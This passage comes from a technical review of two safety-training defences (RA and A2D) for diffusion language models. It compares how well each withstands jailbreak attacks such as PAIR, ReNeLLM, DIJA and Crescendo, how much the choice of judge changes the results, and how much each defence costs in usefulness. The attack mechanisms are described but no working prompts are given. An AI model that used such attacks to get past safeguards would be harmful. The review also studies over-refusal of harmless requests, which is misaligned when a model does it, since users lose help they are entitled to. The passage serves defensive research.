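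Bach and colleagues provide some evidence that hidden harm becomes visible later in generation. They compared the probability of refusal words with that of compliance words while the response was still blank, and measured how well this ratio separated harmful requests from harmless ones, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing. For LLaDA, plain harmful requests scored 0.86, but the PAD attack scored 0.42 and the DIJA attack 0.23, so at the first step these attacks looked more innocent than harmless requests did. Two other measures tracked how fast the model's predictions changed during generation. In stress tests of known attacks, every version that evaded all three measures failed to produce harmful content.

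This supports the idea that a harmful answer leaves a trace. However, outside software detected the trace, and the tests don't show that the model itself acts on it. All the attacks also placed text in the response, so the tests don't cover disguised requests like those of PAIR or ReNeLLM.

Late recovery may also not be easy, since refusal words that Wang and colleagues fixed in the output after the first few steps made little difference. Their models had not been trained to recover, though, which is what RA aims to teach.

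ReNeLLM fits the explanation fairly well. Yamabe and Sakuma suggest that RA's result is weak because an answer disguised as another kind of text may not look harmful even when all its words are in place. But this reason is easy to give after seeing the result, so it shouldn't count for much.

An easy, direct test of recovery would be to take the PAIR attacks that RA withstands and record the step at which the first refusal words become permanent. If this mostly happens in the first few steps, RA has made the model more likely to refuse from the start, but if it happens after compliant words have appeared, the model is recovering. The closest thing to a direct observation of recovery so far is the A2D model that wrote the compliant opening a request demanded and then stopped.

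### Three judges, three answers

Yamabe and Sakuma graded the same tests with GPT-4o, Llama Guard 3 and keyword matching, which counts any response without a refusal phrase as harmful. The table shows how much the results from these three methods can differ.

| Test | GPT-4o | Llama Guard 3 | Keyword matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA with RA, step 32 | 50.7% | 28.3% | 14.3% |
| LLaDA, undefended, PAIR | 44.3% | 5.0% | 41.7% |
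| LLaDA, undefended, ReNeLLM | 92.7% | 77.3% | 65.0% |
| LLaDA with RA, ReNeLLM | 72.3% | 45.0% | 60.0% |
| MMaDA, undefended, Crescendo | 93.0% | 64.0% | 88.3% |
| MMaDA with RA, Crescendo | 55.3% | 65.3% | 90.7% |
| MMaDA, undefended, ReNeLLM | 79.3% | 81.7% | 85.7% |
| MMaDA with RA, ReNeLLM | 81.7% | 50.0% | 65.0% |

On MMaDA, whether RA appears to work against a given attack depends on the judge. With GPT-4o as the judge, RA helps a great deal against Crescendo and not at all against ReNeLLM. With Llama Guard 3, the results are reversed, which a test using only one of these judges would not have shown.

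In the first row, only 14.3% of RA's responses lack a refusal phrase, but GPT-4o rates 50.7% as harmful. So at least 36.4% of responses contain a refusal phrase and are still rated harmful, which is over 70% of RA's failures. For the undefended model at the same step, that share could be as low as 25%. The list of refusal phrases contains some everyday words, which makes the comparison slightly less reliable, but it looks as though either RA often adds a refusal to a response that stays harmful, or GPT-4o is rating refusals as harmful because of the harmful words fixed inside them.

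Keyword matching works better on ordinary refusals than on recoveries. Wang and colleagues found that 97% of LLaDA's safe answers to plain JailbreakBench requests followed the stock pattern of an apology and a statement that it can't help. A good recovery may not contain any such phrase, so keyword matching would count it as a failure. The best way to complete a response around fixed words might instead be a warning or harmless general advice.

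The attacker's text can also affect the grade. In its DIJA tests, *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026), a study of a decoding defence, therefore also has a judge read only the original request and the parts that the model filled in. The same method would suit RA at step 32.

Judges can also rate broken output as safe. In an example from Yusuf and colleagues, two defences kept a response safe only by reducing it to a single token or to incoherent repetition. Yusuf and colleagues also found harmful responses that the judge had passed and harmless ones that it had flagged, so judge errors can make a defence look either safer or less safe than it is.

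Because the judges are so unreliable, the safest conclusions are those that all of them support. One is that RA protects LLaDA at step 16. The rate falls from 88.7% to 8.3% according to GPT-4o, from 80.7% to 2.0% according to Llama Guard 3, and from 62.0% to 6.7% by keyword matching.

### A2D's results

Jeung and colleagues tested A2D on three models with the HarmBench requests. The table shows the ASR before and after A2D training.

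| Attack | LLaDA | LLaDA 1.5 | Dream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request without a tailored attack | 14.6% → 2.1% | 12.7% → 5.0% | 0.2% → 0.0% |
| PAIR | 77.5% → 12.3% | 70.6% → 11.3% | 11.0% → 3.8% |
| ReNeLLM | 56.5% → 16.7% | 58.3% → 22.1% | 41.5% → 9.4% |
| Harmful opening supplied | 69.6% → 1.9% | 67.7% → 3.8% | 64.0% → 0.0% |
| DIJA | 82.9% → 1.3% | 82.7% → 3.5% | 84.4% → 0.0% |
| Average | 60.2% → 6.8% | 58.4% → 9.1% | 40.2% → 2.8% |

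A2D worked best against attacks that supply part of the response, which is what it trains for. It did worst against ReNeLLM on all three models. The best of the other methods was a version of DPO, with averages of 21.6%, 48.6% and 22.7% on the three models. Fine-tuning on safe examples alone made LLaDA less safe on requests without a tailored attack, raising its rate from 14.6% to 44.0%.

Decoding order made little difference to the DIJA results. In five orders, including left to right, right to left and random, DIJA never succeeded more than 3.8% of the time against a model with A2D. Order mattered more for PAIR, which succeeded against LLaDA with A2D 22.5% of the time with left-to-right decoding and 8.8% with right-to-left decoding.

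One of these tests also shows that a broken model can look safe. When Dream generated text from right to left without any defence, PAIR attacks succeeded 0.6% of the time and ReNeLLM attacks never did. Jeung and colleagues explain that the model was mostly producing end-of-text tokens. A2D trains models to produce that same token, so its safety scores mean little without evidence that the model still answers harmless requests.

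The most extreme test gives the model a complete harmful text with one sentence missing. With A2D, this attack's success rate was close to zero on all three models. On Dream, it was zero with A2D and above 60% with every other method. The text around the gap is harmful whatever the model does, so a score of zero makes sense only if the judge looked at what the model added rather than the whole text. Nobody has run this test on a model trained with RA.

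Jeung and colleagues also tried a simple version of A2D on two left-to-right models, training each to stop after a harmful opening. The training carried over unevenly to disguised requests. On Llama 3.1, the success rate of supplied openings fell from 46.3% to zero, but PAIR's fell only from 42.5% to 29.4% and ReNeLLM's from 41.3% to 30.6%. On Qwen 2.5, ReNeLLM's fell from 47.5% to 5.0%, while PAIR's barely changed. So a model can learn to stop every time it is given a harmful opening and still comply with many requests that lead it to write harmful text itself. If the appearance of harmful words were enough to trigger recovery, these drops should have been larger.

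### Why the two methods can't be ranked

The A2D and RA studies differ in almost every part of the test, so comparing A2D's 1.3% against DIJA with RA's 35.7% doesn't show which method is better.

| | RA study | A2D study |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 100 from JBB-Behaviors | First 160 from HarmBench |
| Response length | 128 tokens | 512 tokens |
| Decoding | Random re-masking | Confidence-based re-masking |
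| Judge | GPT-4o, harmful from 3 out of 5 | Not named |
| Undefended LLaDA, PAIR | 44.3% | 77.5% |
| Undefended LLaDA, ReNeLLM | 92.7% | 56.5% |
| Undefended LLaDA, DIJA | 92.0% | 82.9% |

The undefended model is the same in both columns, but its scores differ by more than 30 points on two of the three attacks. A simple correction can't fix this, because PAIR did better in the A2D study and ReNeLLM in the RA study.

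Using the same requests doesn't make the two studies' results comparable. Jeung and colleagues also ran tests on JailbreakBench, the source of JBB-Behaviors, where DIJA succeeded 87.5% of the time against undefended LLaDA, close to the 92.0% that Yamabe and Sakuma found. But after DPO training, DIJA's success rate was 22.5% in Jeung and colleagues' tests and 88.0% in Yamabe and Sakuma's, although both groups trained the same model with closely related methods and data. If training settings can change DPO's measured effect this much, then results from two studies can't settle whether RA or A2D is better.

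A2D is probably the stronger of the two methods when the attacker supplies a lot of text, because a model can stop no matter how many words are already fixed. Either method could be stronger against disguised requests. Comparing them would require training the same model with each method and testing both versions on the same attacks, with the same decoder and judge.

### Attackers who know the defence

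Almost all of these results come from attacks that existed before the defence did, but real attackers can study a defence and adjust. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), which covers language models in general, notes that defences that did well against a fixed set of attacks have repeatedly failed once the attacker optimised against them. It therefore tests each defence against an attacker who knows how that defence works, and treats this as a basic requirement.

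Neither RA nor A2D has had a thorough test of this kind from its own developers. For RA, the closest is the attack that tunes requests with the model's gradients, because it can adapt to the trained weights. RA held this attack to 11.3%, but the attack is designed to make a harmful answer likely at the first step and doesn't account for the model's ability to recover later. For A2D, the closest test used requests that included an instruction not to stop. This is a mild test because it changes only the wording of the request.

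Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *MASKFORGE* that A2D protects much less well against an attack that adapts to diffusion models than against fixed attacks. However, they had retrained A2D themselves, and their copies were also weaker than the originals against existing attacks. RA has not yet had a comparable test.

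## What the training costs in usefulness and compute

Safety training can make a model perform worse on ordinary tasks or refuse harmless requests. Yamabe and Sakuma measured how RA affects performance on ordinary tasks, but not whether it makes the model refuse harmless requests. Jeung and colleagues measured both for A2D.

### RA's scores on eleven tests

Yamabe and Sakuma ran eleven standard tests on each model before and after RA. They also tested the version that always starts from a blank response, which helps to separate the effect on scores of training with a reward model from the effect of starting in contaminated states. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for LLaDA.

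| Test | Subject | Original | Blank-start version | RA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | School science | 53.3 | 53.2 | 53.9 |
| C-Eval | Chinese exams | 66.1 | 66.6 | 66.3 |
| CMMLU | General knowledge in Chinese | 67.0 | 67.0 | 66.9 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 27.9 | 28.9 | 30.4 |
| HellaSwag | Likely endings to a scene | 54.0 | 54.0 | 54.0 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 22.0 | 20.7 | 17.1 |
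| MBPP | Programming | 25.8 | 28.6 | 27.2 |
| MMLU | General knowledge | 64.0 | 63.8 | 63.9 |
| PIQA | Everyday practical tasks | 74.4 | 73.7 | 71.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 47.6 | 50.1 | 53.4 |
| WinoGrande | Ambiguous references | 72.5 | 72.6 | 73.4 |
| Average | | 52.2 | 52.7 | 52.6 |

For LLaDA and LLaDA 1.5, the average score rises slightly, but only because of TruthfulQA. Over the other ten tests, it falls by 0.2 and 0.6 points respectively. MMaDA's average rises from 33.2 to 35.0, and most of that gain remains without TruthfulQA. Yamabe and Sakuma think MMaDA had more to gain because it was poor at following instructions.

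Four of LLaDA's scores changed by more than two points. Yamabe and Sakuma give no margins of error for them, so readers have to estimate which changes are real.

The drop on HumanEval looks the worst, with LLaDA solving 28 of only 164 problems after RA, down from 36. Whether chance could explain this depends on how many problems changed in each direction. If LLaDA lost eight and gained none, a result that lopsided would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. If it lost twelve and gained four, the figure is about 8%. The study doesn't report these counts. On MBPP, the other programming test, LLaDA solved seven more of the 500 problems after RA, so it solved one fewer over both tests. LLaDA 1.5 also lost a little on HumanEval and gained a little on MBPP, and MMaDA gained on both.

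The PIQA drop is more likely to be real. PIQA has over 1,800 questions, and LLaDA 1.5 lost more than LLaDA, falling from 74.9% to 70.6%. The blank-start version lost less than one point on either model, so most of the damage seems to come from the contaminated states. Yamabe and Sakuma suggest that the model forgot something or that its style shifted. The model may also have learned to avoid some harmless instructions, since RA trains it to turn away from half-written instructions when a request is harmful, and PIQA's answers read like short instructions. One could check this by seeing whether the newly missed questions involve things like knives and chemicals.

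TruthfulQA scores rose by about six or seven points on all three models, which is too consistent to be chance. The blank-start version gained about 2.5 points on each, so contaminated states account for more than half of the rise. Yamabe and Sakuma say the reward model made the models more truthful. But the wrong answers on this test tend to be confident claims, so a model that had only become more cautious might also improve.

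LLaDA's gain on GPQA is probably noise. LLaDA 1.5 shows no such gain, and in Jeung and colleagues' experiments, GPQA scores had standard deviations of up to 2.7 points between runs.

Yamabe and Sakuma conclude that training from harmful starting states does negligible damage to general ability, which is fair for every test except PIQA. But nine of the eleven tests are multiple-choice and give the model little or no opportunity to refuse, so a model that had started refusing half of its users' requests could still do well on them.

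### A2D's scores

Jeung and colleagues calculated separate averages for six tests of general ability, two of maths (GSM8K and GPQA), and two of coding (HumanEval and MBPP).

| Model | General | Maths | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 66.6 → 66.2 | 41.4 → 40.6 | 32.6 → 35.0 |
| LLaDA 1.5 | 66.4 → 66.9 | 46.9 → 44.8 | 32.0 → 35.6 |
| Dream | 63.0 → 62.2 | 57.2 → 55.9 | 57.4 → 57.4 |

Maths scores fell by 0.8 to 2.1 points on all three models, compared with 4.4 to 10.3 points after training on written refusals alone.

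These tests are weak evidence about long answers, where a mistaken stop token near the end could spread and cut the answer short. The LLaDA models had only 64 tokens for each maths or coding answer. Dream had up to 1,024 tokens for coding and its average didn't change, but the programs are short.

### Measuring refusals of harmless requests

Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request, usually because it resembles a harmful one. The best-known test, XSTest, has 250 safe requests that resemble harmful ones and 200 unsafe requests for contrast. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) illustrates one kind of safe request with a question about how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a program. OR-Bench has 80,000 safe requests in ten categories, according to *DDOR* (2026), a study of how to find and repair over-refusal. These include a hard set of about 1,000 that several strong models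 refused. OR-Bench also includes toxic requests, so that a model can't do well by answering everything.

A fair test needs both safe and unsafe requests because it is easy to do well on one kind at the expense of the other. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives a stark example with four versions of a model. From the first to the last, refusals of unsafe XSTest requests rose from 91.0% to 100%, while answers to safe ones fell from 55.6% to 26.5%. To combine the two rates, the study takes their harmonic mean, which is low if either rate is low:

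$$H=\frac{2ar}{a+r}$$

Here a is the share of safe requests that the model answers, and r is the share of unsafe requests that it refuses. The first version scores 0.69 and the last version scores 0.42, even though the last version never answered an unsafe request.

A safety classifier such as Llama Guard 3 can't measure how often a model refuses harmless requests, because it labels refusals as safe. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) therefore searches responses for refusal phrases, a method that agreed closely with human annotators in earlier work. Neither method suits A2D, which can refuse by filling the response with end-of-text tokens. The resulting blank response contains no refusal phrase, and a classifier would label it safe. For A2D, the judge has to check whether the response answers the request.

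### A2D on harmless requests

Jeung and colleagues report that models trained with A2D complied with every safe XSTest request, while refusal training and DPO made models refuse more. If they tested all 250 safe requests, the A2D models' true refusal rate on such requests is probably below 1.5%.

They don't say how they counted refusals, though, and a search for refusal phrases would have missed any blank responses.

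Their other test used the 70 longest harmless prompts in OR-Bench. The table gives the share of prompts that each model complied with.

| Model | Original | Refusal training | A2D |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 55.7% | 25.7% | 47.1% |
| LLaDA 1.5 | 45.7% | 28.6% | 54.3% |
| Dream | 14.3% | 4.3% | 12.9% |

On 70 prompts, LLaDA gave six fewer answers with A2D, LLaDA 1.5 gave six more and Dream gave one fewer. Chance could easily produce differences of this size. The total across all three models went from 81 to 80, so A2D made no clear difference overall.

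With A2D, the three models together failed to comply with 130 of 210 harmless prompts, mostly because the original models already refused far too many. Jeung and colleagues nevertheless describe this as robust behaviour "without false rejections in long-form cases", but the test uses long prompts, which need not lead to long answers.

Early rejection, which returns nothing if the model gives end-of-text a high probability at the first step, adds some false refusals of its own. With the threshold at 0.9, it wrongly rejected 1.6% of XSTest's 250 safe requests on LLaDA 1.5, or about four. It should wrongly reject a smaller share of ordinary requests, because XSTest's are chosen to sound dangerous. Anyone whose request is rejected gets an empty reply, with no hint that rewording might help.

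### Why refusals spread

A harmful request usually contains many harmless words. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for help creating a fake testimonial video. Training a model to refuse this request also teaches it to associate "can you help me" and "create a video" with refusing. Xue and colleagues call such harmless cues refusal triggers.

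To test the idea, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each training request and keep the rest. A Llama 3 model without safety training refused 3.6% of these cleaned-up requests. After training on refusals alone, it refused all of them, and it still refused 96.4% when GPT-4o had reworded them to be much less like the originals. Giving harmless examples 80% of the weight in training lowered the refusal rate to 71.4% for the cleaned-up requests and 45.4% for the reworded ones. In a second experiment, the harmless requests that a model refused were closer to the triggers in its internal states than those it answered.

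The choice of harmless examples mattered a great deal. Xue and colleagues compared about 22,000 general instructions from the Alpaca dataset with 248 examples built from the triggers. The table shows the results for training on recovery examples, in which a refusal follows a compliant opening, and for reinforcement learning.

| Model and training | Harmless examples | GSM8K maths problems refused | Hard OR-Bench requests refused | Harmful HEx-PHI requests answered |
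|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, before | None | 0.2% | 4.9% | 62.4% |
| Recovery examples | Alpaca | 51.2% | 99.9% | 3.3% |
| Recovery examples | From triggers | 1.0% | 55.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3, before | None | 0% | 16.8% | 84.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | Alpaca | 0% | 98.5% | 0.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | From triggers | 0% | 57.1% | 9.7% |

(The harmful requests in the Llama 2 rows came with a compliant opening already in place.)

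Examples built from triggers greatly reduced over-refusal but also reduced safety somewhat. Xue and colleagues write that refusals fell below their original level, but in most of their results refusals stayed above it. They also counted refusals by keyword, which can miss a polite answer that avoids the question.

The reinforcement learning rows matter most for RA. With Alpaca, the model refused no maths problems but nearly every hard OR-Bench request. Severe over-refusal can therefore go undetected in ordinary benchmarks, including those that Yamabe and Sakuma used.

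### Harmless pairs in RA

Yamabe and Sakuma noticed over-refusal when they trained RA on harmful pairs alone. They therefore used the whole BeaverTails dataset, harmless pairs included.

Refusal triggers, the harmless cues that a model learns to associate with refusal, suggest why training also needs harmless drafts. In a contaminated state, these cues appear in the draft as well as in the request. Words like "next" and "finally" are common in harmful instructions, but also in recipes. A model that practised only on harmful drafts could learn to abandon anything that looked like a list of steps. A2D carries the same risk because it trains the model to stop at every masked word of a harmful response, however ordinary the surrounding words.

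BeaverTails is probably a better source of harmless pairs than Alpaca. Jeung and colleagues say its safe examples include harmless answers to harmful-looking requests, so they should share many triggers with the harmful examples. But Xue and colleagues worked only with left-to-right models, and nobody has repeated their experiments on a diffusion model.

Yamabe and Sakuma report no over-refusal benchmark, either with or without the harmless pairs, so it is unclear how severe over-refusal was and how much of it remains. RA cut LLaDA's harmful answers to plain requests from 2.0% to 0.0%, but this could mean that the model got better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones or just that it refuses more readily. Their evidence that RA preserves usefulness is limited to eleven tests.

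This gap would be easy to fill. *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* used XSTest on LLaDA, LLaDA 1.5 and Dream to check its decoding defence, and the same could be done for RA. It would be worth running the test both from a blank response and with a few words of a harmless answer already in place, because RA might do well in the first case and still refuse too often in the second.

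### Training time

RA took 15.7 hours for LLaDA, 16.8 for LLaDA 1.5 and 15.6 for MMaDA, each on four Nvidia H100 chips. The LLaDA run used about 63 chip-hours, and each training step took about 23 seconds. At $3 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $190.

Most of this time probably goes on writing responses. If each of the eight requests in a batch gets six responses, every training step has to produce 48 of them, and a response that starts blank takes 128 passes through the network. Starting at intervention step t leaves only 128 − t passes. With a schedule that rises evenly from 0 to t_max, the average number of passes is

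$$128-\frac{t_{\max}}{2}$$

A maximum of 32 gives 112 passes, an eighth fewer than always starting from a blank response. A maximum of 96 gives 80 passes, more than a third fewer. Yamabe and Sakuma's timings show this effect, with training steps getting faster as the intervention step rises. Reinforcement learning therefore takes slightly less compute with contaminated states. The saving is limited because RA starts to produce meaningless text when the maximum is too high.

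Supervised methods need far less compute because the training data already contains the responses. For each example, A2D masks some words, runs the network once and works out the weight changes. Jeung and colleagues put this at 9.7 trillion operations per example, the same as ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 29.0 trillion for their version of DPO. DPO needs six passes to A2D's two because it runs two responses forwards and backwards through the model, then forwards through a frozen copy.

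If A2D's training set has 3,021 examples, the figure in the paper's appendix, ten rounds of training take about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations. By a rough estimate, a single H100 could do this in well under an hour, or in a few hours with the 30,000 examples mentioned in the main text. A supervised version of RA might save a similar amount of compute, but someone would first have to produce safe endings that fit around the harmful words.

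### Uses that remain untested

RA's training responses are 128 tokens long, or roughly 100 words, which is short for a chatbot. Yamabe and Sakuma tested the trained models' safety at up to 512 tokens, but not the quality of long, harmless answers. If the model commits one token per step, doubling the response length doubles both the number of passes and the amount of text in each, so training on 512-token responses would take roughly 16 times as long, or about 250 hours on the same four chips. Committing several tokens per step would shorten the training.

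A more serious gap is the lack of testing on legitimate text about sensitive subjects. A user might ask the model to fill in a blank in a leaflet on overdoses, a security bulletin or a crime novel. Such a draft can look much like an attack, with dangerous words on both sides of the blank. Models trained with A2D almost never completed a harmful document with one sentence missing, but Jeung and colleagues didn't run the same test on harmless documents about the same subjects. Their results therefore don't show whether the model distinguishes harmful documents from harmless ones or just stops whenever the surrounding words sound dangerous. If it just stops, it would be poor at editing text for doctors, security researchers and novelists.

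Over-refusal in other languages is also unknown. RA left LLaDA's scores on the two Chinese tests almost unchanged, but these tests are multiple-choice and don't measure over-refusal. *Who Pays More for Safety?* tested ordinary language models on XSTest and OR-Bench requests in English and five other languages, and the same requests could be used here.

All these results come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A larger model might be better at distinguishing a crime novel from harmful instructions, which would reduce the loss of usefulness. Neither group has tried its method on a diffusion model the size of the 100-billion-parameter LLaDA2.1.
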